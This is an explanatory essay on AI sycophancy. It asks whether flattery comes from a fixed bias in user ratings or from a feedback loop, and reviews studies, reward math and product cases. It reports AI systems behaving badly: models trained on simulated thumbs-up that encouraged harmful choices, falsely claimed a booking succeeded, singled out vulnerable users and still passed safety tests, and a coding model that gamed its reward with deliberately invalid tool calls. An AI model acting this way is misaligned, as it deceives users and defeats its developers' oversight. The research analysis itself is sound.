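Knowing the right answer is also not enough, because p is the rate at which the model agrees after the user has stated the false belief. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants. Every base model already shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted it more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable person. Base models largely kept their answers when a user objected without naming an alternative, while the trained assistants dropped theirs more often. When the user did name one, most of the assistants gave up firmly held answers about as often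 as loosely held ones.

The average reward can also be misleading when training is strong, because exp(βr) gives far more weight to rare replies with very high rewards. In another invented example, agreeing replies still receive a reward of 1.0, but corrections receive 0.4 in 95% of cases and 2.4 in the other 5%, so their average is still 0.5. With β = 1, agreement rises from 40% to 48%, but with β = 4 it falls to 5%, because the few highly rewarded corrections receive most of the weight. A few flattering replies with unusually high rewards could instead increase flattery.

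### From raters' choices to rewards

The Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to turn raters' choices into rewards, sets the difference between two replies' rewards equal to the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Shapira and colleagues average these log-odds over all pairs in which one reply agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and data are unlimited, that average equals the gap in mean reward between agreement and correction. The gap therefore comes from the raters' choices, and optimisation only amplifies it.

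In the 40% example, a gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing reply 62% of the time. With β = 4, the trained model agrees 83% of the time, which is more often than the raters chose agreement. Even a 56% preference, about the size of the largest single effect Sharma and colleagues found, would raise agreement from 40% to 64% with the same β.

But agreeing replies can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than corrections. Suppose nine in ten of them win 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies then win 54% of comparisons overall, but the formula assigns such a low reward to the tenth that their average falls below that of corrections. And if raters' choices don't fit the formula, the average log-odds can even have the opposite sign from the reward gap.

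### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions with known answers from a benchmark by Sharma and colleagues. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggests a wrong answer, for example that muscle can turn into fat without exercise. In others, the user objects to the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers told a language model to support the user in 64 replies and correct the user in another 64. They then scored all 128 with public reward models.

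Agreeing replies received higher rewards on average than corrective ones for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar across three reward models with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. Corrective replies received higher rewards on most prompts, and the theory predicts that training on those prompts would make the trained model less sycophantic.

They tested this prediction with *best-of-N selection*, in which a model writes N replies and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Raising N has much the same effect as raising β, but requires no training. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This was a fairly easy test to pass, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the replies, although a different language model wrote the replies. The researchers also found that one model was more sycophantic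 after reinforcement learning than before.

The 30–40% figure is rough. The two sets of instructions may have changed the tone of the replies as well as their content, and a reward model might give higher scores to an encouraging style. Some prompts are also poorly suited to the purpose. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue, so there is no false belief to correct.

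The three reward models are also small and public, while companies often use larger, private ones. Newer public models vary widely. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often a reward model that had favoured the right answer switched to a wrong one when the user suggested it. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, two recent reward models with 8 billion parameters switched 22% and 24% of the time, but another of the same size switched 50%, close to the 55% of an older, much smaller model.

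The theory assumes unlimited preference data and training that reaches the exact optimum. In practice, data is limited and training falls short of the optimum, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that this could change the predicted effects. They also derived a penalty on agreement that would cancel the amplification, but did not train a model with it.

### What happens in actual training

Experiments with real training confirm that a fixed reward can be enough to produce flattery, though the effects are smaller and less uniform than in the 40% example. Sharma and colleagues studied the reward model that Anthropic used to train its assistant Claude 2. During reinforcement learning, the assistant became more likely to praise texts that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model for best-of-N selection with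 another model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured declined.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from another language model that followed a written grading guide. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make the scoring model favour flattery. For each value, one guide rewarded it and another rewarded its opposite. Models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately more often than models trained to show the opposites, and the gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, even though the guides did not change during training. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions.

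Much of the sycophancy may come from training that happens before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three families of open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models had already reached at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training, the last stage, raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Human preferences may still have contributed earlier, because many of the fine-tuning examples were written by other companies' assistants, which had already been through preference training.

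*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), by Blank, Ying and colleagues, reports a much larger effect for one of the same models, OLMo 3. The share of correct answers it abandoned when a user objected rose from 12% to 32% after preference training on a fixed set of replies written by other models. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points in a similar test, from 60.5% to 63.8%. Their test used a series of increasingly forceful objections, so the model may already have been giving in so often that preference training could add little.

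The rise that Blank and colleagues found needed no feedback loop, but it also doesn't fit the explanation based on raters' bias. Agreement with the user was about equally rare in preferred replies (5.9%) and rejected ones (6.4%). When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, that reply was the preferred one just 10.6% of the time.

The likely cause was which model wrote each reply. In half of the data, a large model wrote every preferred reply and a small model wrote every rejected one, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to objections. Training on those pairs alone raised the trained model's rate of giving in to 35%, while training with the labels reversed cut it to 0.6%. The trained model seems to have learned the differences between the two models, including the tendency to give in, even though the examples never showed it, so a developer who checked the data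 for flattery would have found almost nothing to remove.

### Rating replies to one's own prompts

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why human raters might favour agreement. Raters may find a supportive reply kinder even when they think the user is wrong, or they may share the user's mistaken belief and choose the reply that confirms it. The second bias should be strongest when the rater also wrote the prompt. The researchers therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophantic rewards and models than training on ratings from independent people.

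Independent raters are not a complete solution. Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose between a persuasive reply that endorsed a user's misconception and one that explained the error. They had not written the prompts and could not look anything up. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but did so less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. The experiment did not compare them with people who held the misconceptions.

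The high figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture, because visitors there vote on replies to questions they typed themselves. Across all claims, however, the preference for agreement was slightly stronger in HH-RLHF. The datasets also differ in their prompts, the models that wrote the replies and the instructions to raters, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of raters writing their own prompts. A direct test would have prompt writers and strangers rate the same pairs of replies.

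ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from people judging replies in their own conversations. If the conjecture is right, those ratings favour agreement more than paid strangers' judgements would, even if ChatGPT has never influenced anyone's opinions.

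## Does flattery change the people who give the ratings?

If people simply like it when an assistant agrees with them, training on their ratings produces flattery through a fixed proxy error. For a feedback loop through users, flattery must also change the people who receive it so that they reward flattery more than they used to. In the invented example about a false belief, an agreeing reply earned 0.5 more than a correction at every update. In a loop, that gap would grow, say to 0.6, because users had spent months with an agreeable assistant.

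Several experiments show that flattery affects users, at least for a while. Hardly any have measured whether it changes how people rate later replies.

### How often assistants take the user's side

The best-known study is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). It covers replies that affirm what users have done or plan to do, which is broader than agreeing with a factual claim. The researchers tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others on three sets of prompts: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a signature.

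The paper's most quoted result is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This is a difference in percentage points. On the requests for advice, people affirmed the user 39% of the time and the models about 87%, which is a gap of 48 points but a relative increase of more than 120%. The models affirmed the user in 51% of the Reddit cases and 47% of the harmful ones, and 49 appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47. However, the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero only because the researchers chose posts where the verdict had gone against the writer, and they give no human rate for the harmful actions.

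These percentages also leave out every reply that neither clearly affirmed the user nor clearly declined to. On the requests for advice, that removed 57–86% of each model's replies and 68% of the human ones. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave counts that allow a comparison over all replies. Models clearly affirmed the user in about 25% of them and people in about 12%. The models were still about twice as likely to affirm the user, but the gap shrinks to 13 percentage points, and two of the 11 models did so no more often than people.

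### The effect of one conversation

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a reply saying they were right or one saying they were wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past over eight turns with GPT-4o, which had instructions to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table shows the estimated difference between approving and disapproving replies, in points on a seven-point scale.

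| Measure | Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varying the stated source (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

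Participants also trusted the approving AI 6–9% more in the first and third experiments. When they wrote to the other person in the imagined conflict, 50% of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Participants who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who believed a human had, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

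These experiments compare approval with disapproval, so they can't show whether flattery made people surer of themselves or criticism made them less sure. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and say that people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared flattery with neutral replies in an experiment with 1,099 people. A single flattering conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two teams asked different questions, but criticism may account for part of the effect in the table.

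Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared AI advice with no advice. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made about a third of the decisions alone and the rest after chatting with an AI for about three minutes.

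The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it left people less attached to their first inclination, bringing the decisions of those who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected it to push them apart. The researchers' evidence suggests that the chatbot gave people useful information despite its slant. When the researchers told it to be more supportive, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and the convergence almost disappeared. The results could differ in a quarrel, where people may care more about being right than they do about their first guess in an investment task.

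### The effect of repeated exposure

The clearest evidence that people can gradually adopt an AI's bias comes from an experiment on judging faces, not on flattery. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second each and said whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups.

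Another 50 people then did the task alongside the network. In each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer before seeing the network's. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time when working alone, 50.7% in the first block of trials with the network, and 61.4% in the last. People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no such change.

The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a bias of three percentage points, its bias was also three points. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it chose "more sad" every time.

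A human bias of 3 points became a network bias of 15 and then a human bias of 11 by the final block. That would be a loop gain well above 1, but the researchers never completed the loop by retraining the network on the people it had influenced. They also don't know how long the influence lasted. In this task, people's answers are the training data, so any change in their judgement would directly change what the next network learned. But a chat assistant's users can become more certain of an opinion without rating agreeable replies higher.

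The effect also appeared with Stable Diffusion, an image generator in public use, which depicted financial managers as white men 85% of the time. After viewing its pictures, participants chose a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

Repeated exposure to flattery itself has had milder effects. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, often ones where uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep. Compared with the neutral group, the flattered group became 0.37 points more inclined, on a seven-point scale, to take personal problems to the assistant relative to friends and family. They were also slightly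 less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70).

There was no detectable difference between these two groups on many other measures, including intellectual humility, certainty about their own views and time spent with other people. The shift towards the assistant appeared early and persisted, so it looks more like a fixed effect than one that builds on itself. Three weeks may be too short to tell, and the experiments on social-media feeds may also have been too short.

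*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models designed around users' well-being, describes reports of much worse experiences called "delusional spirals", in which frightened or uncertain users sought answers and the assistant kept affirming a view increasingly detached from reality. These case reports suggest that an assistant can reinforce a delusion, but they don't show how often this happens or whether the delusion would have developed anyway. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 0.26% of users raised the concern that flattery inflates people's self-importance or distorts their view of themselves, but this figure doesn't measure how many people flattery has harmed.

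### How much flattery do people want?

People seem to prefer some flattery to none, but they don't seem to want ever more of it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of assistant without labels, 54.6% most wanted to keep using the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. The neutral assistant was less flattering than an ordinary one because the researchers had removed any validating language from its replies in a second step.

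In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. People rated the version told to put accuracy first 0.5 to 0.8 points lower than the ordinary version on five-point scales for respect, satisfaction and trust. But they rated the two versions told to flatter no higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users often. There was no detectable difference between versions in how often people changed their opinions. The instructions also changed the model's tone, so people may have disliked the way the accuracy-first version disagreed with them more than the disagreement itself.

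Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, but by less than a tenth of a point. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, similarly found that trust and perceived competence first rose and then fell as the amount of validation increased.

Many users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* called praise irritating and complained that compliments at the start of a reply wasted time and made ChatGPT less credible. A participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, said, "I don't want a sycophantic bot."

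The GPT-4o update of April 2025 provoked a public backlash within days, even though users had seemed to like it in OpenAI's A/B test. Irritation may build too slowly to show up in a short test, or the people who complained may not have been the ones who gave a thumbs-up. Tastes do differ, since other users protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o that August.

If people give their highest ratings to a moderate level of flattery, training on those ratings should push an assistant towards that level and then stop. A feedback loop would push it further only if people who got used to flattery came to want more of it. If they grew tired of it instead, they would prefer less, and the loop would dampen itself.

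### Do flattered users reward flattery more?

Cheng and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which users' preference for sycophantic models and the training of those models reinforce each other. Their experiments show that people have this preference, but not that it grows. Participants rated only one reply or one conversation, so the results are also consistent with a liking for approval that stays the same over time.

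Thumbs ratings from real users have a similar limitation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined ratings of Anthropic's Claude in conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. When a distortion seemed to have occurred, the share was still above average for beliefs but well below average for values and actions. One possible reason is that people who act on bad advice find out it was bad, while people who adopt a false belief may never learn that it's false. Training on these ratings would then discourage some kinds of flattery and reward others. But the study compared different conversations, so it can't show whether earlier flattery changed how anyone rated later replies.

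The three-week experiment comes closest to testing whether flattery changes how people rate. Participants rated the flattering assistant as more helpful than the neutral one, but helpfulness ratings did not rise over the 12 conversations. Helpfulness is probably the measure most like a thumbs-up, so this is modest evidence against a strong feedback loop over a few weeks. The only rating that rose was how well participants felt the assistant understood them, and it rose faster in the flattered group. If thumbs ratings depend on feeling understood, the reward for flattery could grow with use.

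Even this doesn't settle the question, because each participant rated only one kind of assistant. The flattered group might have started to feel better understood by any chatbot they had grown used to, including a candid one. A direct test would end with every group rating the same flattering and candid replies without knowing where they came from. If people who had spent weeks with a flattering assistant preferred the flattering replies by a wider margin than the other groups did, exposure would have changed what they reward.

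Ratings could also shift without any individual's taste changing. If people who enjoy flattery keep using an assistant and people who dislike it leave, the remaining raters will favour flattery more. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to a flattering assistant, which fits this idea, but participants stated that intention after a single exchange. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task, and gave a few of them their choice. Participants were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot after talking to the extra-flattering version than after the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be chance.

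If users' growing preference for flattery were shaping training across the industry, newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024. This is evidence against a strong feedback loop, but it isn't decisive, because some companies were training against flattery during the same period, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

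## When does training on user ratings become a feedback loop?

Training on user ratings becomes a feedback loop only if the assistant's behaviour changes the reward, or the data from which the company estimates the reward. A company may train an assistant on users' ratings, release it, collect new ratings and train again. If users judge replies exactly as they did before, each round of training applies the same biased reward again, and the assistant can become more flattering every time without a feedback loop.

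The company could check this by scoring the same set of replies, half flattering and half candid, at every round with the reward then in use. If the flattering replies lead by the same margin each time, the proxy error is constant. If their lead grows, and would have grown less under a more candid assistant, the assistant is amplifying the error. The comparison with a more candid assistant matters because tastes can also change for unrelated reasons, such as an advertising campaign that brings in a different kind of user.

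Users might come to prefer flattery, or those who dislike it might leave, though experiments have found little evidence of either so far. The reward model could also change while users stay the same. If the company retrains it only on ratings of the current assistant's replies, and nearly all of those are flattering, it has few candid replies to learn from, much as police records contain no discoveries from streets that officers never visit. The reward model's mistakes about candid replies can then persist.

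A change in the mix of replies is not enough to make training on user ratings a feedback loop. Any system that learns by trial and error gets feedback on its latest attempts, so its data change as it improves. For example, a chess program reaches new positions as it gets stronger, but the rules for winning stay the same.

### A fixed reward and a moving one

The invented assistant again starts by agreeing with a false belief 40% of the time. An agreeing reply scores 0.5 higher than a correction, and each round of training has an optimisation strength (β) of 1. Now suppose that users get used to agreement, so that the gap of 0.5 grows by as much as the agreement rate has risen since the start. When the rate has risen from 40% to 52%, for example, the gap is 0.62. The table shows the agreement rate after each round.

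| Round | Fixed reward | Moving reward, each round continues from the last model | Moving reward, each round restarts from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| 2 | 64% | 67% | 55% |
| 3 | 75% | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 83% | 92% | 56% |

If each round builds on the last, the moving reward ends at 92% and the fixed one at 83%. The difference is smaller than it looks, because two more rounds with the fixed reward would reach 93%.

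Even the faster climb in the middle column doesn't prove there is a loop. A developer who kept the reward fixed but raised β from 1 to 1.25, 1.54 and 1.83 would get the same four percentages. Scoring the same replies at every round would show whether there is a loop. In the middle column, the gap between their scores rises from 0.50 in the first round to 0.92 in the fourth, whereas with a fixed reward it would stay at 0.50.

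In the last column, users react just as strongly to agreement, but the developer retrains the original model on the latest reward each time. There is still a feedback loop, because the gap still widens, but agreement rises by 12.4 points, then 3.1, 0.8 and 0.2, and levels off at about 56%. The loop gain is roughly a quarter, so users would have to react more than four times as strongly before a small deviation could grow. Whether a loop grows out of control can depend as much on how the company trains its model as on how its users change.

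### When does retraining settle down?

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out a general condition for restarted training of this kind. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on the new defaults. Each time it retrains, it picks the model with the lowest loss (the measure of error that training minimises) on data the previous model helped to produce.

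The condition depends on three quantities:

- *Sensitivity* (ε) is the most the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the least work it would take to turn one into the other, as if they were heaps of earth.
- *Smoothness* (s) is a limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. If s is large, a small change in the data can pull the model a long way.
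- *Strong convexity* (γ) is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. If γ is large, the data hold the best model firmly in place.

Perdomo and colleagues write the smoothness s as β, which is unrelated to optimisation strength. They prove that retraining two models, each on the data it produced, leaves them at most ε × s ÷ γ times as far apart as before. This ratio is an upper limit on the loop gain. If it is below 1, retraining converges on a single stable model from any starting point. If it is 0.5, ten rounds shrink a deviation from that model to less than a thousandth of its original size.

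One of their examples, about a biased coin, also applies to borrowers. Suppose that 60% of a group would default if the bank had no influence, and that every 10 points by which the predicted rate exceeds 50% add 3 points to the real rate, so the gain is 0.3. The first model predicts 60%, and the bank's reaction raises the real rate to 63%. The second model predicts 63%, which raises the real rate to 63.9%, and the process settles at 64.3%. The bank's predictions are then accurate, so comparing predictions with outcomes would reveal no problem, even though the bank has caused the extra 4.3 points of defaults.

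A feedback loop can settle on a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which retraining converges on the worst possible model, the one with the highest error when its own effect on the data is included. This can happen when the limit on the gain is between 0.5 and 1.

The condition is also a worst-case guarantee, so when ε × s ÷ γ is above 1, retraining may run away or may still converge. The formula ignores the direction of a reaction, so it covers reactions that oppose a prediction as well as those that reinforce it. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is always the opposite of what the model predicts, and retraining flips between 0 and 1 forever.

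Two assumptions make the result hard to apply to chat assistants. The first is a strongly convex loss, which language models don't have. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the guarantee no longer holds if any one of its conditions fails. The second is that the same model always produces the same data, regardless of when a company releases it. This would be false if users' habits built up over months, because their ratings would also depend on every assistant they had used before. Later work, including *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), covers more ways of training, but a company would still have to measure how much its users' ratings change in response to its model.

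### Repeated training on simulated thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models over many rounds on ratings from simulated users. They started mainly from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose safety training made nearly all of its replies harmless.

In each round, the latest version of the model held new conversations with another language model, which played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model to give more replies like the thumbs-up ones and fewer like the thumbs-down ones, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

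| Setting | What the simulated users rated highly | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that always failed | Not hearing about the failure | Falsely report success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky first step, such as trying smoking | The conversation after they had taken it | Leave out the drawbacks |
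| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared in three models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

Most people would not give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that told them to start drinking again, so the researchers repeated the therapy setting with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the others rewarded sound advice. Each conversation began with a short description of the user's background and character. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from these descriptions and to encourage harmful behaviour only with them. It scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

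The safeguards helped in some settings and failed in others. Williams and colleagues mixed in examples from public safety datasets, but the model still learned harmful behaviour even when these made up as much as 75% of the training data. The extra examples improved its scores on the standard tests, which made the problem harder to detect. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from claiming false success, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

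This was not a self-amplifying loop by the test of scoring the same replies. The simulated users were the same in every round, so a given reply in a given conversation would have earned the same rating in the last round as in the first. The researchers similarly avoided the word "tampering" because they thought the model was exploiting a flaw in users' ratings rather than changing how users rate.

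The advice setting comes closer to a feedback loop. If the simulated user took the risky step, they had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model's advice therefore changed its later reward, but only until the conversation ended. The next simulated user started afresh, so no change in taste could build up from round to round. The experiment shows how much harm repeated training on a fixed reward can produce, but it can't show what happens when users change as well.

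### Competing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied a more commercial kind of approval. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. One method trained the model on the winning message. Another, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

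The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged which messages were misleading.

| Task and model | Gain, percentage points | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
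| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, but Llama's social media posts became more accurate even as they became more popular. Qwen's sales pitches became slightly more misleading with almost no gain. Populist language also became more common in the election statements, appearing in 29.9% of Qwen's, up from 26.7%.

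The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is an increase from 1.66% to 4.79%. Two of the abstract's other comparisons combine results from different training runs. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but the gain came from Llama trained only on winning messages and the deception from Llama trained with text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

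El and Zou then repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. The models still gained votes, sales and engagement. On average, populism and misleading sales pitches increased again, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch, choosing it in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

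The experiment contained none of the "competitive feedback loops" that the abstract mentions. Each model made a single pass through its training examples, and the audience never changed. Rival sellers did not respond to each other's exaggerations, as they would in the "race to the bottom" that the paper warns about. The harm came from a fixed proxy error, because the simulated audience could not check the claims and sometimes preferred the false ones.

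### Products trained on their own users

Real users can change, so products that learn from them could contain a true loop. An early example of such a product is the app Chai, whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to predict signs of engagement, such as whether the user would continue the conversation. The app then generated several candidate replies, usually four, and sent the one that the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-N selection.

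This made conversations up to 70% longer. The choice of proxy mattered, as a 30-day test with new users showed.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations most was the least effective at bringing people back.

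Irvine and colleagues kept the chatbot's own parameters fixed, so their test did not complete the loop. They proposed as future work a "data fly-wheel" that would retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn on the latest conversations. Their test does provide evidence for one link in the loop, because the chatbot's behaviour changed which users were still there a month later, and those users would have supplied the next round of data. It is unknown whether the users who stayed would have rewarded different replies than those who left.

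Meta went further and trained the language model itself on user feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji, or "Love Reaction", that people can attach to replies from Meta's assistant. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. They trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether a reply would get a heart, and added its score to separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the language model in a live A/B test, with at least a million prompts each.

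| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so the assistant learned to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version that weighted hearts most heavily sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not finished. Its tone also became more cheerful, while its helpfulness score fell.

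This looks like a fixed proxy error, because the flaw was already in the data. Before the new training, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. Han and colleagues report no second round, in which hearts for the new assistant's replies would have trained a new reward model. A second round might have weakened the error, since users who got a goodbye in the middle of a conversation would have had little reason to give it a heart.

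Coding tools repeat the cycle much faster. The Tab feature in the editor Cursor suggests the programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that releasing a new version and collecting data for the next training step took one and a half to two hours. It explains the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 25%.

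The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the main benefit was fewer interruptions. GitHub also describes improving its rival tool, Copilot, in response to developers' feedback. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate, but a higher rate alone doesn't indicate a feedback loop.

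Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor released a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

Composer learned to hack its reward in two ways during training. It uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

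The incentive was the same throughout, although a steep fall that continues from version to version looks like a runaway loop. Asking a question was always safer than making a risky edit, and each round of training pushed the model further toward asking. The broken calls did keep unfavourable examples out of the training data, but under a rule that Cursor had set from the start, so this too was a fixed error.

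A true loop could still form in such a tool. Accepted suggestions become part of the code that the next suggestions depend on, and programmers may come to accept them less carefully. The two articles from Cursor don't report whether users judged the same suggestion differently after months of use. With many rounds a day, even a small change per round could add up quickly.

### Was April 2025 a feedback loop?

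The sycophantic update to GPT-4o probably happened because OpenAI began to optimise harder for a proxy with a fixed error. If thumbs ratings already favoured agreeable replies, giving those ratings more weight in a single round of training would be enough to make the model more flattering, even if nobody's taste changed.

The timing is also evidence against a loop within the episode. The new version was in general use for only a few days, so the ratings that trained it must have come from people using other versions, and any loop would have to involve those versions. That is possible, because OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and described thumbs ratings in its first statement as a normal part of training. Flattery in one version could have made users more favourable to flattery, and their ratings could then have shaped the next version.

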